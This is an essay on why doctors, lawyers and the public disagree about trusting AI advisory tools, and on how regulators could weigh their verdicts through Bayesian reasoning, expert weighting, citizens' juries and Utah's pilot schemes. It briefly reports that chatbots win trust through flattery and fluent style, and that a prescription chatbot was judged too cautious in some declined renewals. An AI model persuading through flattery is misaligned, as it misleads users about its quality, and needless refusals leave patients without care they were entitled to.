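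Knowledge may help people judge an adviser's reliability because it partly replaces feedback. In earlier experiments reviewed by Jones and colleagues, people sometimes recognised a bad human adviser without ever learning the right answers, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much less accurate than their own. Someone who is usually right can take an adviser's disagreement as a sign that the adviser is wrong.

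Judging a tool by comparing its answers with one's own first opinion stops working once the tool is right more often than the professional. When dermatologists using the CORA assistant disagreed with it and one side was right, CORA was right 171 times and the dermatologist 48 times. A doctor who counted every disagreement as CORA's error would have judged a good tool to be bad. So as tools improve, professionals' distrust becomes weaker evidence if it comes from comparing answers with their own first opinions, and stronger evidence if it comes from checking answers against outcomes or references.

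### Different questions, alternatives and versions

The groups may also disagree because they use the tool for different things, as when patients ask it routine questions and doctors see the complicated cases. If so, they should agree once they judge the same questions, and until then a regulator can accept each group's verdict for its own task. Differences in use can also make professionals trust the tool too much. A lawyer who describes a dispute carefully probably gets better answers than her clients do, and her trust should fall if she reads her clients' conversations with it.

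Professionals and the public may disagree about a tool because they have different alternatives to it, even if they agree on how reliable it is. A lawyer and a tenant who can't afford one may agree that a chatbot errs in 18 cases out of 100, but only the tenant will call it good. If this explains a disagreement, trust should be highest among people with no professional to turn to, and the disagreement should shrink if a survey asks for an error rate instead of asking whether the tool is "reliable".

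Experience with an older model gives a regulator evidence about a version that people may no longer use. Distrust based on an older version should depend on when a person last tried the tool, and should fall when she tries the current one. Outdated experience would explain why professionals are warier than the public only if professionals' experience were older. Most American doctors in the AMA's survey already used AI, but mainly for summaries and notes, so their opinion of its diagnoses could still be out of date. Old experience can also make people too trusting, since GPT-5.1 invented more of its legal citations than an August 2024 version of GPT-4o did.

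### Style, income and status

If users trust an AI tool because it writes fluently, they should trust its wrong answers about as much as its right ones, and rewording an answer without changing its content should change how much they trust it. Survey respondents in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) named the way AI presents information, and its objective tone, as reasons to trust it. Some were inclined to trust either AI or humans regardless of the information's content.

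Conversation adds to the effect. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, discussing a question with a language model persuaded participants substantially more than reading a single line stating the model's answer. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion, and people who enjoy effortful thinking were best at resisting. A company can add flattery to a good or a bad chatbot, so the trust that flattery wins is not evidence of quality. Presentation can also sway professionals, as it did the dermatologists when a cited passage seemed to support a wrong answer.

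If professionals object to AI tools out of concern for their income or status, we would expect them to object most to uses that replace paid work and least to uses that remove chores. Doctors' attitudes fit this pattern, since many use AI for notes but oppose patients using it to interpret scans. But those attitudes fit equally well with doctors being able to spot errors in the interpretations that patients would miss.

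Professionals who would lose work to an AI tool have reason to object to it even if it is good. Their objections may still be correct but are weaker evidence that the tool is unreliable.

### Different views of the same harm

Professionals and the public might agree on how often a tool errs but disagree about whether that is acceptable. This disagreement should persist even when both groups see the same error rates, as when patients still object after seeing a hospital's performance figures. It is about whether the tool is reliable enough rather than how reliable it is.

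*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments published from 2020 to 2026, concludes that people may underuse beneficial AI because they can't see how it works, want to keep control or distrust the institution behind it. Someone with these reasons would refuse an accurate tool as readily as an inaccurate one.

Professionals and the public seem to share the worry that AI will dehumanise healthcare, so this worry may explain why both resist a tool better than it explains why they disagree. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies, reports that almost 62% of participants in a study of AI for allocating donor livers thought that AI would dehumanise healthcare, and this belief was the best predictor of whether they rejected this use of AI. In another study, almost 55% of students and 48% of teaching staff named dehumanisation as the most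 significant drawback of AI and robotics in healthcare. The review groups these students and staff with health professionals.

### How trust varies between fields

These causes probably matter to different degrees in medicine, law and finance. Ploug, Jørgensen and Holm (2026), in *Drivers of trust in AI across the domains of finance, law, and healthcare*, asked three representative samples of about 300 Danish adults which AI systems they would trust. One sample considered a house loan, another guilt in an assault case, and the third a skin cancer diagnosis. Each person chose six times among three systems, which varied in six features.

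Precision mattered most for the diagnosis, while having a professional responsible for the final decision mattered most for the loan and the assault case. Public objections are therefore more likely to concern accuracy in medicine than in law or finance, where a company might win people over by having a professional sign off on decisions, without making the tool more accurate. In all three fields, lacking a desirable feature reduced trust in a system more than having it increased trust.

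Responsibility matters to patients as well. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), an Australian survey focused on AI-written consultation summaries, 32% of participants reported low trust in health AI and 16.4% high trust. Participants repeatedly commented that a clinician should review the output and that the health system should be accountable for it. Many had presumably never been able to count a tool's errors, whereas the Danish respondents could compare systems by their stated precision.

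*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) studied how people react when AI corrects a human expert. The 157 participants played students planning their courses with an adviser. Some advisers missed an invalid course choice, then corrected it after checking a rule book, asking an AI tool or receiving an automatic warning from one. In a follow-up, 166 other people imagined being patients while watching a video of a technician scanning a leg for a blood clot. The technician either made no errors or made two and corrected them using a reference book or AI.

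Every course plan and every scan ended up right. Yet across both studies, people who had seen an error rated the expert's trustworthiness at 68 out of 100, compared with 79 among those who had not. The researchers found no sign that this penalty differed between fields. The way AI entered the work did matter differently, as average ratings of the expert's competence (from 1 to 7) show:

| How the expert checked the work | Course planning | Leg scan |
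|---|---|---|
| Rule book or reference book | 5.87 | 4.61 |
| AI, when the expert asked for it | 5.67 | 4.99 |
| AI that monitored automatically | 5.73 | 5.71 |

The differences in course planning could be due to chance. In the leg scan, automatic monitoring made the technician look more competent than either alternative. Patients may have good reason to prefer it, since it could also catch errors that a technician doesn't suspect. But the course-planning study used an interactive simulation and the scan study used a video, so the difference in field may not be the only reason the results differ.

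People who saw the AI catch an expert's errors did not trust it significantly more than people who saw it confirm flawless work, although they had better evidence that it worked. A useless program that approved everything would have looked just as good when the expert made no mistakes. This suggests that watching a tool at work does not alone teach lay people how much to trust it. However, the AI in these studies was never wrong, so they can't show how people would have reacted to its errors.

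The subject of a text can by itself affect how much people trust it. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated their trust in paragraphs about medicine and wellness at 4.15 on average, compared with 3.85 for finance and 3.84 for information about AI, even though the experiment treated all three subjects in the same general way.

Nationality matters much more. Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, analysed the willingness of 30,994 people in 35 countries to hand socially important roles to AI. Willingness differed by nearly 30 percentage points between countries, even after the researchers adjusted for people's beliefs and feelings about AI. People in many countries can use similar chatbots, so differences in the tools are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Differences in access to doctors and teachers may explain part of it.

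### How much a verdict is worth

A group's verdict on a tool is evidence about the tool only to the extent that a different tool would have changed the verdict. If a doctor objects to every AI tool, a regulator learns nothing about this one from her objection. The same goes for users who trust every tool that writes well.

Suppose a regulator thinks a new tool is equally likely to be good or bad, where "good" means that it errs rarely enough on a stated task. From past cases, the regulator knows that professionals object to 80% of bad tools and 40% of good ones. Users trust 70% of good tools and 60% of bad ones. These rates are invented. Among 100 bad tools and 100 good ones, the verdicts would come out as follows:

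| Professionals | Users | Bad tools | Good tools | Chance the tool is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Trust it | 48 | 28 | 63% |
| Object | Distrust it | 32 | 12 | 73% |
| Approve | Trust it | 12 | 42 | 22% |
| Approve | Distrust it | 8 | 18 | 31% |

When professionals object to a tool and users trust it, the tool is bad in 48 of 76 cases, or about 63%. The regulator can get the same answer by multiplying even odds by 80 ÷ 40 for the objection and 60 ÷ 70 for the trust, which gives odds of about 1.7 to 1 that the tool is bad.

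The professionals' objection alone would raise the chance that the tool is bad from 50% to 67%. The users' trust lowers that by only about 4 points, because they trust bad tools almost as often as good ones. If they trusted 70% of good tools but only 20% of bad ones, their trust would lower the chance to 36%, and the regulator should lean towards the users.

Now suppose that professionals object to 70% of good tools instead of 40%, perhaps because they fear for their income. They still object to 80% of bad tools, but when they object and users trust the tool, it is now bad in 48 cases and good in 49, so the chance that it is bad is about 49%. The regulator therefore learns almost nothing from the disagreement. Professionals who want their objections to count should be able to point to tools that they approved.

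The reverse disagreement also loses its value as evidence. When professionals approve a tool that users distrust, the chance that the tool is bad is 31% with the original professionals and 47% with the more hostile ones.

The seven causes affect these rates in different ways. Noticing errors leads professionals to object to a larger share of bad tools, and fluent style brings users' trust in bad tools closer to their trust in good ones. When the groups have different tasks or alternatives, the calculation is misleading because they no longer mean the same thing by a good tool.

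The chance that a tool is bad also depends on how common bad tools are. If only one new tool in five were bad, an objection from the original professionals combined with users' trust would leave a 30% chance that this one is bad. Nobody seems to have measured these rates for doctors, lawyers or financial advisers. Measuring them would require both groups' verdicts on a set of tools of known quality.

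### When both groups have the same source

Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the two verdicts are independent once we know whether the tool is good or bad. This means that among bad tools, users are as likely to trust those that professionals object to as those that professionals approve, and the same is true among good tools.

The assumption of independence fails if both groups got their opinion from the same source. Doctors and patients may both have read that ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of its test cases, which was a misreading of the study. Suppose users always reach the same verdict as professionals on half of all tools, and judge the other half independently as before. Then if both groups reject a tool, the chance that it is bad is 68% instead of 73%.

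In this example, a disagreement remains just as informative, because it can occur only when users have judged for themselves. The chance that the tool is bad therefore stays at 63%.

But a shared source can also make the groups disagree. Suppose an advertising campaign announces the end of the family doctor, and it wins over every user and offends every doctor, however good or bad the tool is. If half of all good tools and half of all bad ones had such a campaign, a tool that professionals objected to and users trusted would have only a 54% chance of being bad. A regulator who knew that a tool had such a campaign should ignore the disagreement altogether.

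### People who know of each other's opinion

Doctors and patients learn what the other group thinks, and under certain conditions they could not then go on disagreeing. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and then receive different information. Aumann (1976) proves in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

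Suppose a doctor and a patient both start out thinking a tool has a 50% chance of being bad. The doctor tests it and it does badly, as 80% of bad tools and 40% of good ones would, so she raises her estimate to 67%. The patient has a good experience with it, as he would with 60% of bad tools and 70% of good ones, so he lowers his to 46%. When they tell each other these estimates, each can work out what the other saw. If they also agree on how informative both experiences are, they will both arrive at 63%.

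Real professionals and users don't meet the theorem's conditions. They often start from different beliefs, as the people inclined to trust AI and those inclined to trust humans did. They also disagree about how much weight the other side's opinion deserves. If the patient thinks that doctors object to anything that threatens their income, the doctor's 67% gives him no reason to change his mind. Their opinions are rarely common knowledge either, because a doctor who reads in a survey that most users trust a chatbot learns neither what they saw nor how they reached their opinion. The theorem also concerns a single event, but the doctor may mean that the chatbot is bad at complicated cases while the patient means that it is good at simple ones. Finally, the theorem assumes that people update their beliefs correctly, but many people in the experiments on advice did not.

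So a lasting disagreement shows that at least one of Aumann's conditions fails, but it doesn't prove that either group is irrational. Finding out which condition fails is a good way to identify the cause.

Philosophers have asked a related question about disagreement between "peers", people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging the matter. *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (2009) takes up an example from Christensen's *Epistemology of disagreement* (2007). Friends are splitting a restaurant bill, and two of them, who have been equally good at such sums in the past, work out each person's share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Before they check, it seems that neither should be confident in their own answer.

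In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) argues that we should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as our own, because denying this leads to an absurd result. Suppose a doctor considers a colleague her equal but assumes, whenever they disagree, that the colleague is probably wrong. After 100 disagreements she could conclude that she is the better judge without having checked a single answer. Critics reply that equal weight ignores the evidence itself, since when two friends get different answers to a sum, the arithmetic supports the one who did it correctly.

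Elga's argument applies to professionals and users even though they aren't peers. Doctors reason in the same circle if they decide that users are poor judges because users trust a tool that doctors distrust. So do users who decide that doctors must be protecting their income because doctors object to the tool. Each group needs independent evidence to discount the other, such as the experiments in which people without feedback trusted good and bad advisers equally. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* makes a similar point, that equal weight would be trivial if we could refuse to call someone a peer simply for rejecting our reasoning.

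Splitting the difference would still be the wrong rule. Halfway between the doctor's 67% and the patient's 46% is about 56%, but they reach 63% by combining what they know. The doctor and the patient have seen different things, unlike the two friends at the restaurant, who read the same bill and so have no separate evidence to combine.

Elga's view also covers people who are better or worse judges than we are. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* quotes his general rule, which is to ask what probability we would have given the claim beforehand if we had imagined these circumstances, including the disagreement. The regulator's calculation does the same with known rates. It gives professionals more weight than users only because professionals' verdicts are more closely tied to the tool's quality.

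Even users who defer completely to professionals should take their own evidence into account. Elga calls an adviser to whom we defer completely a "guru", and says we should believe what we expect the guru would believe if she also had our extra evidence. So if a patient treats his doctor as a guru and she thinks a chatbot is unfit for diagnosing rashes, he should ask what she would recommend if she knew that the next appointment was six weeks away.

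## How institutions could weigh the two judgements

Even after working out why doctors and patients disagree about an AI tool, a regulator needs a procedure for deciding whether to allow it. The procedure has to take account of both groups and produce a decision even if they never agree. Institutions have tried several such procedures, though mostly on things other than AI.

### Separate approvals for professionals and the public

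A regulator can approve a tool for one kind of user but not another. A company would test its chatbot with the intended users, such as doctors or patients, and each approval would cover only the group that took part.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects something like this for medical devices such as insulin pumps. Its 2016 guidance on how people use devices in practice (human factors) recommends that manufacturers identify the tasks where a mistake could do serious harm and watch people attempt them in realistic conditions. It recommends testing at least 15 people from each group of users, so a pump for both nurses and patients should be tested with at least 15 of each. Observers note mistakes and near misses, then ask participants what went wrong.

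A test with 15 people will reveal most of the ways users go wrong, but not how often they do. If 1 user in 20 misreads a chatbot's advice, there is a 46% chance that nobody in a group of 15 will. A regulator therefore also needs a larger trial that measures results.

The accuracy of an HIV test can depend on who uses it. The OraQuick mouth-swab test detected more than 99% of infections when trained staff used it, but a home version detected about 92% when untrained people used it. Roughly 1 infected person in 12 therefore got a false negative result from the home version. The FDA approved it in 2012 anyway, partly because it gave people who avoided clinics another way to get tested.

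American law makes a similar distinction for software. Under a 2016 act of Congress, some software that advises health professionals falls outside the FDA's rules on devices if those professionals can review the basis for its advice themselves. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify for this exemption.

This arrangement works well when doctors use a chatbot themselves but object to patients using it, because a trial with patients can test whether the objection is justified. The arrangement helps less when a woman distrusts the software that reads her mammogram. The radiologist is the user, so the trial would be with radiologists. It could show that the software finds more cancers, but the woman would have no say unless the hospital also let her decline its use.

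The boundary between the two approvals is also hard to enforce. A hospital can keep a scanner away from the public, but anyone can open a general-purpose chatbot. Regulators may not cover these chatbots either. Britain's financial regulator, for example, doesn't cover them when savers ask for advice. A company could get a chatbot approved for professional use, and most of the chatbot's use could still come from the public.

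### Experts estimate the risk and the public sets the limit

A regulator can divide the question of whether to use an AI tool into two parts. Professionals and AI specialists estimate how often the tool will cause harm, and members of the public decide how much harm they would accept in return for its benefits.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments to offer, followed this principle for more than a decade. Its scientific committees judged how well treatments worked. From 2002, a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public advised on questions of value, such as whether a patient's age should affect decisions.

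*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight and the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher. If institutions took these figures literally as the public's limit, they would decide every dispute against AI.

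But the 4,000 figure has little to do with whether a chatbot can judge a rash. It rests on forecasters' estimates of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, for instance through biological weapons. Noetel compares the risk to five airliners crashing every day, or about 600,000 deaths a year. The death toll seems to be an average that includes a small chance of an enormous disaster, not a count of people AI is killing now.

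It is also unclear what the aviation standard would mean for a chatbot. Suppose people hold 10 million conversations a year with a triage chatbot, 1% of them about emergencies. If the chatbot misses 5% of the emergencies and 2% of those patients die as a result, it causes 100 deaths a year, or 1 in 100,000 conversations. A standard of one death in 30 million conversations would allow one death every three years. Under the same assumptions, a telephone line staffed by doctors who missed 3% of emergencies would cause 60 deaths a year and fail the standard too, so a regulator who applied it consistently would have to close both.

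The aviation question also involved no trade-off, but other questions in the survey did. Half of the respondents wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. If the other half would, at least 44% of the sample expected aviation-level safety but would accept a far greater risk for a large enough benefit. These answers are compatible, because people can expect a standard and still accept some trade-offs. In another question, 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

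The 94% is good evidence that Australians want strict safety rules, especially since only 23% trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. But it can't serve as a limit for a particular tool. A regulator would learn more by asking people about a specific trade-off, such as how many unneeded referrals they would accept to avoid missing one patient. The choice between two models in *CARE-Bench* depended on that trade-off.

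Under this arrangement, professionals who oppose a tool must express their objection as an estimate of harm. If that estimate is within the public's limit, they are really arguing for a stricter limit, which isn't theirs to set. The public can object by lowering the limit, which can block a tool that every professional likes.

The two jobs are hard to separate. The doctors who tested ChatGPT Health made value judgements when they decided which emergencies to include and how urgent each one was. Professionals who dislike a tool can also overestimate its harm, so a regulator needs some check on their estimates.

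### Weights that each group earns

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed such a check at Delft University of Technology and described it in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. In his "classical model", each expert answers the questions that matter for the decision, along with others from the same field whose answers the organisers know but the expert doesn't. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, judging that there is a 5% chance the true value is below the low figure and a 5% chance it is above the high one.

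Over 20 questions with known answers, the truth should fall below the expert's range about once, above it about once, and nine times on each side of the middle figure. The organisers measure how far the actual pattern departs from this:

2 × 20 × the sum, over the four intervals, of s × ln(s ÷ p)

Here s is the share of true answers that fell in an interval, and p is the share that should have (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance, which can be looked up in a standard statistical table (chi-squared, with three degrees of freedom). An expert whose counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2 gets a result of 1.8 and an accuracy score of 0.62. An expert whose counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4 gets a result of 12.4 and a score of 0.006, because her ranges are far too narrow.

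Cooke also measures how informative the ranges are, since a range of 0% to 100% is always correct but tells you nothing. An expert's weight is the accuracy score multiplied by the informativeness score, or zero if accuracy falls below a cut-off. Colson and Cooke (2017) compared this weighting with equal weights in 33 studies, using known answers that they had held back from the weighting. Weighting by record did better in 26 of them on a measure combining accuracy and informativeness. It did better because its ranges were narrower, although it was somewhat less accurate.

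Those studies weighed experts against one another, and no regulator seems to have used the method to weigh doctors against patients. But the method also works for people without professional qualifications. Before each trial of a new tool, a regulator could ask a sample of doctors and a sample of patients how likely the tool is to meet the required standard.

The Brier score is a simpler measure that suits such yes-or-no results. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the tool passed and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. A doctor who believes a tool has a 70% chance of passing expects a score of 0.21 if she says so, but 0.30 if she says it is certain to pass.

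Here are invented forecasts for five tools:

| Tool | Result | Doctors' forecast | Doctors' score | Patients' forecast | Patients' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rash chatbot | Failed | 20% | 0.04 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Mammogram reader | Passed | 80% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Medicines chatbot | Passed | 30% | 0.49 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Prescription renewals | Passed | 50% | 0.25 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Scan explainer | Failed | 20% | 0.04 | 20% | 0.04 |
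| Average | | | 0.172 | | 0.212 |

Suppose the regulator weights each group in proportion to how far its score beats 0.25, and ignores any group whose score doesn't. The doctors beat it by 0.078 and the patients by 0.038, so the doctors get 67% of the weight and the patients 33%. The doctors were right to accept the mammogram reader that patients feared, but the patients were right when the two groups disagreed about the medicines chatbot.

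Five tools are far too few to set the weights reliably, however. If the medicines chatbot had failed, the doctors' average score would have been 0.092 and the patients' 0.372, and the patients' weight would have fallen from a third to zero. A regulator might need dozens of comparable trials, and by then companies would have replaced the tools. The scores also measure only how well each group predicts whether a tool will pass, so they don't give either group a better claim to choose the standard.

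### Citizens' juries and mixed panels

Choosing the standard suits a citizens' jury better. Organisers recruit a dozen or more people, chosen to resemble the wider population, and pay them to spend several days hearing and questioning expert witnesses. The jurors then discuss the question among themselves and make a recommendation. In a mixed panel, professionals are members too.

Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) describe two five-day juries in Britain, each with 18 people, that considered AI for diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, screening job applicants and deciding which offenders should be offered rehabilitation. Jurors chose between systems that were more accurate and systems that could better explain their decisions. They preferred accuracy in the medical cases, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy in the other two. Precision also mattered most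 for a skin cancer diagnosis in the Danish survey, so the juries' result is unlikely to be peculiar to these 36 people.

There is some evidence that juries can bring lay people closer to professional opinion. In New Zealand, a jury of 11 women in their forties considered whether the government should offer free mammograms to all women of their age. Almost all favoured it at the start, but after hearing about false alarms and missed cancers, they voted 10 to 1 against (Paul, Nicholls and colleagues, 2008). Many experts also doubted that screening did enough good at that age.

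The New Zealand case was one small jury on a technology that the women were inclined to trust, so it can't show whether a jury might also calm unjustified fears. In most juries the professionals are witnesses, and nobody measures whether they change their minds, so any measured narrowing of the gap comes from the lay side. A better experiment would put doctors and patients on the same panel, ask both groups for their opinions before and after, and compare them with people who hadn't taken part.

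If doctors object to a tool, jurors can ask them which errors they have seen and whether they stand to lose work. Jurors can also explain any objections the public has.

Whoever picks the witnesses can influence the result, though. Groups of like-minded people also tend to become more extreme through discussion. Even a perfect jury changes only its own members' minds, and millions of other patients may see no reason to defer to 18 strangers.

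### Limited release with conditions for widening it

When opinions can't settle the matter, a regulator can let a small number of people use the tool under supervision and set conditions for expanding or ending its use. The US state of Utah has done this by temporarily waiving the usual rules, for legal services since 2020 and for AI prescriptions since January 2026.

A Utah Supreme Court pilot scheme lets approved organisations offer services otherwise reserved for lawyers and the firms they own. Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025), in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, report that by January 2024 the scheme's 51 approved organisations had provided 76,216 services and drawn 14 complaints, nine of them about harm such as a wrong legal result. That is about one complaint per 5,400 services. The evaluation gives a rate of 1 in 4,011, which doesn't match its own counts.

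A low rate of complaints is weak evidence that the services were good, because clients often can't judge their quality and nobody collects comparable figures for ordinary lawyers. Three audits found no substantial harm, but they covered only a few organisations.

The trial also hardly tested services with little or no lawyer involvement, which lawyers fear most. Only one organisation won approval for such a service, and it withdrew before launching. A draft report of August 2026, among the papers for the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), acknowledges that AI able to handle complex legal tasks arrived about five years after the trial began, and that its makers offered it directly to consumers without seeking authorisation. The trial usually had two staff, which the working group considers too few.

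The trial is still running and is authorised until August 2027, according to the Utah State Bar's *Utah Legal Services Innovation Office*. The working group proposes to replace advance approval for software with a permanent exemption. An AI tool could give legal help as long as it prominently warned users that it isn't a lawyer, that what they tell it isn't confidential and that it can make mistakes. The court had not adopted this proposal when the group met to discuss it in September.

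A warning leaves the decision with users, and many young British investors would rely on AI alone even though most know it makes mistakes. American states have weighed the two judgements differently in regulating AI legal tools. Texas relies on a disclaimer. Colorado has promised not to prosecute providers for three years if they meet conditions that include supervision by a lawyer or other quality checks, but the promise excludes cases involving prison or child custody. Legislators in New York are considering a ban on legal advice from chatbots.

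Utah's prescription trial began with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The chatbot checks the patient's identity, prescription and medical history, then either renews the prescription or passes the patient to a doctor. The trial covered 192 drugs at the start, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), and excludes controlled substances. Doctors review every request in the first phase, a 10% sample in the second, and randomly chosen cases in the third.

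Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. When the AI declined to renew, the reviewers thought it too cautious 31% of the time. For every 1,000 requests, these rates imply about 22 renewals that neither doctor would have approved on the information available, and 87 needless referrals.

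Those figures are biased in the tool's favour, because the reviewers worked for Doctronic. The second doctor also looked only at cases where the first had doubts, so this second review could raise the 91% agreement rate but not lower it. The state has since started an independent evaluation. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious harm but didn't yet have robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

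Doctors had little say at first. Members of the state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news, and 11 of them called for the state to halt it. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the five people overseeing the pilot were AI specialists and none was a doctor. The state continued the pilot but set up a joint working group with the board. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, records that officials also removed one drug from the list. Seven months after the launch, doctors were still reviewing every request.

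Utah has meanwhile approved more pilots. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that issues first prescriptions for acne creams. A doctor approves each one for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the pilots on 9 October and reported that two of the state's health systems had signed on.

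As described, Nolla's stages depend on the number of patients, and no error rate is set for ending the pilot. A hundred patients without a dangerous mistake wouldn't rule out a serious problem. If the app made such a mistake in 1% of cases, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients. The chance would be 8% for 250 patients, the number whose renewals Doctronic's doctors had to review at first.

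When doctors move from approving every prescription to reviewing a sample afterwards, their review mainly measures how often the tool is wrong, rather than protecting each patient. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, also points out that a state like Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, which may require FDA approval for such tools.

Limited release also suits a tool that the public distrusts. A hospital could offer AI-supported mammogram reading to women who agree to it and continue to have two radiologists read everyone else's mammograms. The main weakness of limited release is that volunteers are seldom typical. People who sign up for AI prescriptions, for example, probably trust AI more than their neighbours do and perhaps have simpler medical problems, so good results among them may not apply to everyone else.

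### A triage chatbot that patients trust and doctors oppose

Suppose a health service is considering a chatbot that tells people whether they need to see a doctor within a day. Patients want it, but doctors oppose it. The service decides that people using the chatbot must recognise at least 90% of urgent cases without too many healthy people going to a doctor. It plans to combine forecasts by both groups, tests with each kind of user, and a limited release. The figures in this example are invented.

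Before any testing, samples of doctors and patients forecast the results:

| Statement | Doctors' forecast | Patients' forecast | Result of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses using the chatbot will recognise at least 90% of urgent cases | 60% | 90% | True (94%) |
| Patients using it alone will recognise at least 90% | 30% | 90% | False (84%) |
| Patients will recognise at least 10 points more with it than without it | 40% | 90% | True (84% against 70%) |

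Weighting the two groups by their performance on the five earlier tools gives a combined forecast of 50% for patients using the chatbot alone. That forecast favours neither outcome, so the health service has good reason to pay for a trial.

A trial recruits 200 nurses and 400 patients, and gives each person one urgent case and one harmless case to judge. The nurses and half of the patients use a chatbot, and the other patients rely on their own judgement. The nurses recognise 188 of their 200 urgent cases, the patients with the chatbot recognise 168 of 200, and the patients without it recognise 140 of 200. All three groups send acceptably few harmless cases to a doctor.

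The service therefore approves the chatbot for nurses on its telephone line, but not for general public use. The doctors were right that patients would fall short of the standard, but wrong to doubt that the chatbot would help them. The doctors average 0.203 over the three forecasts, and the patients 0.277. The weight given to the patients' judgement falls from 33% to 17% over all eight tests, mostly because they were so sure that patients would reach 90%.

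Patients who can't reach a doctor would still do better with the chatbot than without it. So the service opens it to the first 1,000 people who seek help when surgeries are closed. A nurse reads each conversation within an hour and phones anyone whose urgent problem went unrecognised. Before it starts, the service publishes its conditions for continuing. It expects about 100 urgent cases, and it will widen the release if users miss no more than 10 of them, stop if they miss more than 25, and otherwise repeat the stage with an improved version.

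If users do as well as in the trial, they will miss about 16 urgent cases, with a 6% chance of missing as few as 10 by luck. If real patients do much worse than the trial's participants and miss 30% of urgent cases, there is an 84% chance that the service will stop.

At six minutes each, reviewing 1,000 conversations takes 100 hours of nurses' time. If an improved version meets the condition, the service could open it to 10,000 people and have nurses review one conversation in ten. If 1,000 of those people had urgent cases and the chatbot missed 10% of them, 100 people would wrongly think they could wait, and about 90 of them would get no call from a nurse. On the trial's figures, 300 would have made that mistake without the chatbot. The service should therefore offer the chatbot only when surgeries are closed, because a patient who could have seen a doctor may be worse off using it.
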